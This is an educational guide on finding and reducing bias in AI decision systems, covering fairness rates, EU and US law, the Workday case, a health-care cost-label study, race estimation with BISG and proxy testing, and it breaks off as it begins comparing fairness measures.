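# Finding and reducing bias in AI systems: what engineers need to learn

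## What bias in an AI system means and why engineers answer for it

Bias in an AI system is an unjustified, systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people or how well it performs for them. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, set loan terms, pick patients for extra care and answer questions in ordinary language. Cars and robots use them to detect people. In all these uses, a system can serve one group worse than another without anyone intending it. Engineers who build or run such systems increasingly have to look for these differences, correct them and keep evidence that they did.

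Applying the definition requires judgement. A breast screening programme that invites women but not men treats the sexes differently, and hardly anyone objects. Whether a difference is adequately justified depends on the system's purpose, the alternatives and the law, and an engineer, a manager and a judge may well disagree about it.

### Three things called bias

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, where estimates miss in the same direction on average. Suppose a hospital's model overestimates every patient's stay by one day. The error is the same for everyone, and if the hospital uses the predictions only to order linen, no group of patients is worse off.

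A system can also perform worse for one group without having any systematic error. For example, a museum might estimate its visitors' ages from camera images to publish the average. Suppose the estimates are within two years of the true age for lighter-skinned visitors and within six for darker-skinned visitors, and are too high as often as too low. The errors cancel out in both groups, and no visitor gains or loses anything. The gap in performance would matter if the museum used the software to decide who pays the child's admission price.

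Now suppose a firm screens applicants for office clerk jobs with a model that predicts exactly how much weight each person can lift. The firm would reject far more women than men, for a reason unrelated to clerical work. This difference in outcomes is unjustified even though the model makes no errors, so a more accurate model would not help.

The remedies have little in common. The hospital subtracts a day, the museum needs better images of some of its visitors, and the firm has to stop asking about lifting. The hospital's fault is therefore better called systematic error, with the word "bias" kept for unjustified differences between groups in performance or outcomes.

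### Where bias enters

When a retail chain wants a model to rank applicants for shop work, someone must first choose the goal. Favoring applicants who will stay two years counts against people who leave because the shifts clash with caring for a child or a parent, even though the goal sounds neutral. The ranking would be different if the goal were to find people who will sell a lot.

Building the model then requires labels, the recorded outcomes it learns to predict. If the label is whether a manager hired the applicant, the model learns to imitate past managers, including any who preferred younger applicants. If the label is a supervisor's rating, the problem may be the measurement, since two people with the same sales can get different ratings. It also matters who is in the data, because if only a handful of past applicants were over 60, everything the model learns about that age group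 comes from those few people.

Deleting age from the data may not prevent age discrimination, because other variables can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for it. The year an applicant left school is a proxy for age, and postcode can be a proxy for race. Age and race are protected attributes, which means that law or policy forbids discrimination based on them, as it does for sex and disability.

The model itself also adds bias. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, so a pattern that holds for the largest group counts for more than one that holds for a small group. Bias can also come from how people use the model. Recruiters may read only the first page of the ranking, or the chain may apply a model of shop work to warehouse jobs. Records of the people the chain hires also become part of next year's data. A team that examines only its data will miss the effects of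 the choice of goal and the recruiters' habits.

### Scores, thresholds and the four kinds of decision

Most systems that judge people produce a score, a number meant to rise with the chance of some outcome. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The chain interviews everyone above it and rejects everyone below. Each decision has four possible results. A selected applicant who would do the job well is a true positive, and one who would not is a false positive. A rejected applicant who would have done the job well is a false negative, and one who would not have is a true negative. Here are invented results for two groups of 100 applicants.

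| Decision | Group A, would do the job well | Group A, would not | Group B, would do the job well | Group B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Rejected | 10 | 40 | 6 | 56 |

Engineers describe such a table with a small set of rates.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that truly has the outcome | 50% | 30% |
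| Selection rate | share of the group that the system selects | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | share of people with the outcome whom the system selects | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | share of people without the outcome whom the system selects | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | share of selected people who truly have the outcome | 80% | 63% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 38/50, or 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this system does too, even though a capable applicant has the same 80% chance of selection in either group. Formal measures of fairness address which of these comparisons should count, but they can conflict.

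Moving the threshold changes most of the table. A lower threshold lets in more capable applicants and more unsuitable ones, so the true and false positive rates rise together. The chain never finds out how the people it rejected would have worked, so in practice the lower row is largely an estimate. If supervisors mark group B down unfairly, its base rate of 30% reflects their bias.

### Professional codes, standards and the European duty

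Engineers' mildest form of responsibility comes from professional codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, tells its members in its 2018 code to "be fair and take action not to discriminate", and asks for extraordinary care in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine learning systems. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) commits members to treat all persons fairly and not to discriminate, which concerns an engineer's own conduct more than the behaviour of the systems they build. Neither code has much force, because a society can expel a member but most software engineers need neither membership nor a licence to work.

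Technical standards are more specific about the work. Under IEEE 7003-2024, a team keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias over the life of the system. In it, the team identifies the people affected, examines how well the data represent them and plans for drift. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers ways of treating unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict a number. Under both, the organisation decides how large a disparity is acceptable. Both are voluntary, though a customer can require them in a contract.

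The draft European standard prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. It is one of several standards written to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

Article 10 of the Act places the duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. They must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative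 of the people on whom customers will use the system. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory bodies had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. In the recitals they still called bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest", and Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lets more organisations process sensitive personal data for that purpose, under strict conditions. EU equality law, which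 prohibits indirect discrimination by neutral-looking rules, already applies.

### Discrimination law in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 10, so discrimination law mainly governs bias in AI systems there. It has two branches. Disparate treatment means basing decisions about people on a protected attribute, as when an employer tells its engineers to lower the scores of older applicants. Disparate impact means an unjustified difference in outcomes caused by a seemingly neutral rule.

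The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful, because Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, was aimed at consequences as well as motives.

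Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now proceeds in three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm (National Women's Law Center [NWLC], 2026). For a scoring system, this last step means looking for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that does the job about as well with a smaller disparity.

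Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability. President Trump's order of April 2025 set out to end it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *When Machines Discriminate*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expressly eliminated the "effects test" for lending from 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 7 August the Federal Trade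 Commission announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*).

The fullest argument for the retreat is in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its choices until those results look safe. It concludes that such adjustments are themselves decisions based on race, and that the government may not push private employers into doing what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009),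 in which the city of New Haven lost in the Supreme Court for discarding a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.

They concluded from this that employers should have an easy defence. A practice need only serve a valid business purpose in a rational way, and courts should presume that tests and background checks are related to the job. The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and produce evidence of an available, equally effective alternative.

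A group of former EEOC officials replied on 1 July, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out their objections. They argued that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since even the 1964 text covers practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also argued that the constitutional argument relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and does not address how the majority reconciled the two branches of the law. Finally, they said the Justice Department offered no evidence that the usual reading pushes employers into race-based decisions.

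Much of this dispute depends on how hard it is to defend a practice that has a disparate impact. If the defence almost never succeeds, employers have a reason to manage how many people they hire from each group. If an employer can keep a test by showing that it predicts good work, that pressure is much weaker, and the doctrine's burden is mainly the work of checking tests. The 1991 wording, which refers to business necessity, is closer to the second case than to a presumption that every test is related to the job.

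Disparate impact matters more for AI than for a paper exam. A model has no intent for a court to uncover, and the engineers who trained it may not have intended to discriminate either. A ban on intentional discrimination alone would therefore seldom cover a model that had learned a proxy for race from old records. For this reason, the former officials called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions.

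The disparate impact doctrine is still law. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal an act of Congress, and Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not bind federal courts. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own statutes. The guidance is less secure. The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

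Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing at all. The Office holds that even a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an engineer who retunes a model because of its selection rates by race may be creating evidence of disparate treatment. But if engineers never check those rates, the employer has little to show a court in a disparate-impact case. Measuring the rates does not change anyone's outcome, so the greater legal risk probably lies in what a company does with the results and the reasons it writes down.

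### Colorado and the Workday case

Colorado's 2024 AI act went further than any other state's law. It would have required organisations that use AI for important decisions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, before the act had taken effect. In May the governor signed a replacement, which Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes as concerned mainly with notice.

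The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must give their customers documentation of a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations and how to review its output. Organisations that use the system must tell people so, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer a meaningful human review on request. Both must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. However, it also sets out how courts divide fault between the developer and the organisation using the system when someone sues under existing discrimination law, which may matter more to engineers than the notices do.

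The state published interim draft rules on 6 October and promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

A federal court in California is considering the same question of whether the maker of a tool or the employer that uses it is at fault, in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In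 May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim, and in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that its customers, more than 11,500 organisations, switch on and configure the disputed features themselves. It argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that those features scored them. It adds that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence,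 from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Stronger evidence would be a difference in those rates between older and younger applicants. The data that Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and nobody else in the case has compared the rates. The court has not ruled on any of this, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. But much of the argument already concerns choices that engineers make years earlier: whether a system logs whom it scored and with which settings, and whether anyone can later connect the scores to a protected attribute.

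### The order of the work

The order of the tasks matters because a mistake in an early one spoils the later ones. A team first chooses what the system should predict and checks whether the data can support it. It then chooses a measure of fairness, preferably before anyone has seen results, so that nobody can pick the measure that makes the system look best. Next, the team tests the system. If the system scores people, the team compares rates between groups. For a language model, it often uses paired tests, which compare the outputs from two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. For a vehicle, it checks how reliably the sensors and software detect different kinds of people.

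If the team finds an unjustified difference, it tries mitigation, which means changing the data, the model, the threshold or the use of the system to reduce bias. It then tests again, because a fix for one group can harm another. After release, the team monitors the system because both the applicants and the people using the scores will change. Throughout this process, somebody has to decide whether a remaining difference is acceptable and whether to release the system. Records of those decisions form part of the evidence for an audit, a documented test of the system against a stated standard by its maker or an outsider.

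## Choosing what to predict and checking the data

The team's first task, before anyone trains a model, is to write down the decision the system will inform, the people it affects, and what each kind of error does to them. This needs no data. Suppose a hospital uses a system to decide which patients are sick enough to be offered a dedicated nurse. A false negative leaves a sick person without help, while a false positive gives a place to someone who needed it less, so the hospital should worry most about the patients its system misses. If an agency uses a system to flag benefit claims as possible fraud, it should worry most about the people flagged, because a false positive can stop an honest family's income, while a false negative costs the agency money.

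The team should also ask whether to build the system at all. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit that begins after an institution has set the objective may do no more than certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework already includes a step for explicitly deciding whether to go ahead or stop.

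In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus describe two warning signs. One is that ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information the model would use. The other is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. Their example is predictive policing, where a more accurate model would not resolve most of the ethical objections. Stoyanovich and Wood assign the essay to their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

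### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Next, the team compares the label with what it wants to know. The two are seldom the same, because organisations don't directly record qualities such as need or merit. Teams instead train on a related measure that an organisation has already recorded.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to find patients with complex needs for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used data from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. A score in the top 3% put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile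 prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

Researchers can rarely look inside a commercial system, but in this case they had the inputs, the scores, the later costs and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. They could therefore compare the scores with both cost and health. The algorithm looked fair on cost, because Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

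Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Lack of insurance does not explain the difference, because every patient in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that travel, inflexible jobs and childcare keep poorer patients from using care, and that discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them also contribute.

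The study's best-known figure, a rise in Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped patients by hand. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that a closer measure of need would have produced this rise, but the researchers tested new labels separately, by training three models on the hospital's data, again without race. This is what each model's top 3% of patients looked like.

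| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The simulation's 46.5% was much higher, probably in part because it used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them. The 26.7% figure is the better guide to what an engineer could achieve.

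The table also shows that the model trained on chronic conditions finds fewer of the expensive patients, so a hospital that only wanted to control its spending might prefer the cost label. But the evidence is that these programmes do not lower total costs. They mainly prevent medical crises, and labels based on avoidable cost or illness fit that purpose better.

Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had picked the sickest patients at each score. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost.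 With the same inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### When the record of illness is incomplete

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it has a related weakness, since a condition enters the record only after someone has diagnosed it. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often conditions were missing from the records of people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia.

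The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Given the same inputs, one set learned to predict recorded diagnoses and the other learned to predict the blood results. When each model could pick 10% of people, those trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases. For anaemia, that meant 15 tests for each case found instead of 11.

For diabetes, training on diagnoses instead of blood results lowered detection only among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. Most of that gain came from testing many more people. The model trained on blood results selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for a test, against 26% for the model trained on diagnoses, and in both cases only about 3% of those tested had diabetes. Blood sugar readings of this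 kind may also be higher in South Asian and Black people for the same underlying sugar level, so even a laboratory value is an imperfect label.

The pattern was reversed for anaemia, which doctors recorded more often in non-white and poorer participants than in others with similar blood values. An engineer who assumed that records always undercount illness in disadvantaged groups would have corrected the anaemia data in the wrong direction.

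Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four labels, and the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people whose blood already showed anaemia. A team that tests its model against the same flawed label it trained on will not see this problem and may choose the worst model. The team can avoid this by using a second measure of the real target, even if it covers only some people. In the study, training on blood results from a random tenth of participants worked at least as well as statistically correcting the diagnosis records.

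In some fields no second measure exists. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that someone could measure with enough effort, such as health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as who has committed a crime. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends, so a team predicting crime cannot fix the label by collecting more arrest records. It can change how it uses the system or reconsider whether to build it.

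For each candidate label, the team asks what has to happen before a person's outcome enters the record, and whether that is equally likely in every group. It then trains a quick model on each label and compares which people the models select. If the selections differ as much as they did in the health-care study, the engineers choose the label together with the people accountable for the decision.

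### Finding out who belongs to which group

All of these comparisons require knowing which patients are Black. It is usually best to ask people how they identify, but some will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. A team can also pay annotators to judge group membership from photographs or profiles. Their labels record how strangers see a person, which suits a test of whether hosts turn away guests who look Black, but they are unreliable for less visible traits, such as disability or religion.

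US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how the bureau applied the method to car loans and other credit. The bureau has since dropped the effects test for lending, but draft Colorado rules for insurers still provide for estimates of this kind.

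BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, according to the census. It then adjusts those shares for where the person lives, using Bayes' rule:

$$\text{updated probability of a group} = \frac{\text{surname share} \times \text{place share}}{\text{sum of these products over all groups}}$$

The surname share is the proportion of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the place share is the proportion of the whole group that lives in that place. The CFPB works through the case of someone called Smith who lives in California.

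| Group | Share of US Smiths | Share of the group's US adults living in California | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |

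The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The chance that this Smith is Black falls from 22.2% to 16.6%, because Black Americans are less likely than Americans in general to live in California. In practice, the bureau used the few streets around the address instead of the whole state.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That fails when relatives with the same name settle near one another. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the method also depends on the census, which undercounts minorities and omits rare surnames from its list, many of which are minority surnames. The method has only six categories, so it cannot reveal a disparity that affects, say, Vietnamese but not Japanese Americans.

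### How estimated race distorts a gap

Many analysts count a person as Hispanic or Black only if the estimated probability is at least 80%, which can undercount both groups. The CFPB tested this rule on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race it knew. The rule counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. According to the bureau's table, it would have counted 5,210 applicants as Black, although 11,871 had reported being Black. Adding up the probabilities instead gave a much closer estimate for Hispanic applicants, 11,516, but overestimated the number of Black applicants by a fifth.

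Even when the number of people in each group is estimated well, the measured gap between groups can be wrong. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. Based on the race voters stated, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. The researchers then estimated everyone's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

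Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. Of those it labelled White, 11% were Black. Suppose each White voter paid a baseline premium and everyone else paid their own group's average. People labelled Black would then pay $2.08 above the baseline on average, because the White voters among them lower the average. People labelled White would pay $0.37 above it on average, because some of them are not White. The measured gap would be $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

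When the researchers used the actual premiums, however, they measured a gap of $3.42, which is larger than the true gap. The method is more likely to put a Black voter in the White group if they live in a mostly White postcode, and the reverse is true for White voters in mostly Black postcodes. It therefore partly sorts people by postcode, which also affects their premiums. Premiums in this dataset vary only by postcode, age and sex, so the effect is probably stronger here than in loan data, where income and credit history matter too. But *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which such errors changed the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

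*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is statistically biased unless race makes no difference to the outcome once surname, address and the other recorded facts are known. Whether race makes such a difference is often what the analyst wants to find out. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues propose a correction that makes a different assumption about surnames, and it cut the error by up to 84% when they tested it on differences in party registration. A team that has to use BISG should keep the probabilities, compare them with self-reported race for at least a sample of people, and treat the result as a reason to look further, because neither a small measured gap nor a large one settles whether the system is biased.

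### Sensitive data under Article 4a

In Europe the obstacle is privacy law, which allows an organisation to process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a team can compare men with women under the ordinary rules.

Article 4a of the AI Act provides a ground for testing. The provider of a high-risk system may process special categories as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

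- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
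- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The same conditions now cover companies that use high-risk systems and those that make or use other AI systems, provided the bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to test. The European Union intended the permission to apply before the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare.

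Two of the conditions will be awkward in practice. Because no other party may see the data, a provider cannot simply send the file to an outside auditor. The provider must also delete the data after correcting a bias, so it needs new data and a new justification to check whether the bias has returned.

Those conditions reflect a disagreement over whether to collect this data. People have good reasons not to tell an insurer their religion or ethnic origin. The data could leak, or the company could use it to discriminate, which collecting it was supposed to prevent. But an organisation that never collects the data cannot find disparities between groups, and neither can anyone who sues it. Xin and colleagues observe that rules meant to ensure fairness often restrict the data needed to test for it. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the group data and run the comparison, so that the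 insurer sees only the result.

A test for bias does not need everyone's data, so it conflicts with privacy less than it seems to. Self-reported ethnicity from a few thousand volunteers may reveal more than estimates for a million customers, and it can be kept in a file that the people building the model cannot open. The privacy argument is much stronger against a permanent ethnicity column in the main database.

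### Who is in the data and who is missing

Once the team has group data, it first counts the people in each group and in combinations such as older women, because a dataset can have many women and many older people but few older women. It also counts how many people in each group have the outcome. A file with 2,000 older applicants may contain only 15 who got the job. Jeong and colleagues left any group with fewer than 30 cases out of their comparisons. Giving the few cases more weight in training may help the model learn from them, but it adds no information about the rest of the group.

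The right comparison is with the people the system will be used on, who may differ from the general population. In 2010, 14% of American adults were Hispanic, but only 7% of mortgage applicants were. A dataset with 7% Hispanic applicants represents the applicants correctly, but it doesn't show why so few Hispanic adults applied.

Selective samples are harder to spot because the data contain no outcomes for the people left out. A lender knows whether a borrower repaid only if it granted the loan. Suppose it received 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approved 800 from group A and 300 from group B, and that 90% of the borrowers in both groups repaid. If loan officers demanded higher incomes from group B, those 300 borrowers are unusually well off, and the data don't show how an ordinary applicant from group B repays, even though the equal repayment rates make the data look balanced.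 The lender can buy records of how rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere, but these cover only people whom another lender accepted. A cleaner remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants just below the threshold and accept some losses in order to learn how they repay.

Hospital records are also selective, because they cover only people who go to hospital. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) imitates this in a simulation that includes too many people with health insurance and stable housing, and too few with low medical confidence. The researchers chose the weights for these groups from earlier literature, so the simulation illustrates the problem but does not measure its size. A team can check whether its own data has the same imbalances.

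Labels that record someone's past decision, such as "hired" or "promoted", need a separate check. The team can take a few hundred old files, remove the names and other signs of group membership, and ask two experienced people to judge them again. If the new judgements favour one group more than the old ones did, the old label is probably biased. If the reviewers often disagree with each other, the label is too noisy to tell whether it is biased.

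Engineers should also count missing values by group. Suppose income is blank for 4% of group A and 20% of group B, because more people in group B earn cash. Deleting incomplete records removes a fifth of group B. Filling the gaps with the overall average gives those people an income that mostly reflects group A. If the model learns to treat a blank as a bad sign, the blank becomes a proxy for the group. Whether a value is missing can carry other information too. In the UK Biobank data, the presence of a recent blood sugar test mostly shows whom doctors already knew about. Among people in the diabetic range, 99% of those tested in the previous year already had a diabetes record, against 39% of those not tested.

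### Testing for proxies

To look for proxies, the team trains a simple model to predict a protected attribute, such as race, from all the inputs the real system would use, and tests it on people held out of the training data. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The team then removes inputs, first one at a time and then in related groups, to see which ones carry information about the attribute.

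Proxy tests often produce high scores. BISG is a proxy test that estimates race from surname and address, and it scored 0.95 for Black applicants in the CFPB's mortgage data. A lender that deletes race but keeps names and addresses therefore removes very little of the information about race.

A high AUC shows that the attribute can be predicted from the inputs, but not that the system uses it or that using it is unjustified. The team still has to judge whether each strong proxy is justified. Years of experience, for example, reveal age but may also predict good work. If postcode reveals race and adds almost nothing to the prediction of whether a driver will crash, as may happen, the team should drop it or replace it with something closer to the risk, such as annual mileage.

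Even a thorough search for proxies does not fix biased labels, which is the main reason deleting the protected attribute rarely removes bias. The health-care algorithm never used race, and neither did the three retrained models, yet the retrained models' shares of Black patients ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%. Kusner and Loftus add that almost every input can carry some history. A person's number of earlier offences, for example, partly reflects how the police treated people like them. A team that deleted every such input would have little left to predict with.

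Deleting protected attributes can also do harm. If the same blood sugar reading means something slightly different in different ethnic groups, a model without ethnicity as an input has to apply one rule to everybody, and that rule will fit the largest group best. In the United States, though, using protected attributes in a model that scores people can be disparate treatment, so there is a legal reason to keep them out of most such models. That is a reason to remove race from the inputs, but not from the file used for testing.

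### What a dataset record should contain

While the team still remembers all of this, it writes it down in a dataset record, a short document that stays with the data. The main entries for the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which patients to offer extra care |
| Worst error | A very sick patient does not get an offer |
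| Real target | Need for care |
| Label | Total medical cost in the following year |
| Known difference between target and label | Black patients cost $1,801 less a year with the same number of chronic conditions |
| People covered | Primary care patients of one large hospital, 2013 to 2015 |
| People missing | Anyone without insurance, and anyone who goes elsewhere |
| Source of group data | Patients' own reports in hospital records |

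The record should also give the number of people and outcomes in each group, the share of values missing for each input in each group, and the result of the proxy test. It should name the person who chose the label and list the labels they rejected. Where the data include special categories, it should state the legal ground for using them, who has access, and when they will be deleted. Each new version of the data needs a new entry because, for example, a change to a hospital's billing system can change what a cost label means even if the model stays the same.

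The rows on target and label matter most when someone wants to reuse the data. Total cost is a good label for predicting next year's budget but a bad one for choosing patients, and a colleague who finds the file three years later can learn that only from these rows.

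## Choosing a measure of fairness

Once a team has a label and data it can defend, it chooses which comparison between groups will count as evidence of bias. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 published measures of fairness, more than 20 of them widely used. Most are variations on a few ideas, and one invented example can show how those ideas differ.

A lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would. The lender's model approves 480 repayers and 80 defaulters in A, and 320 repayers and 120 defaulters in B.

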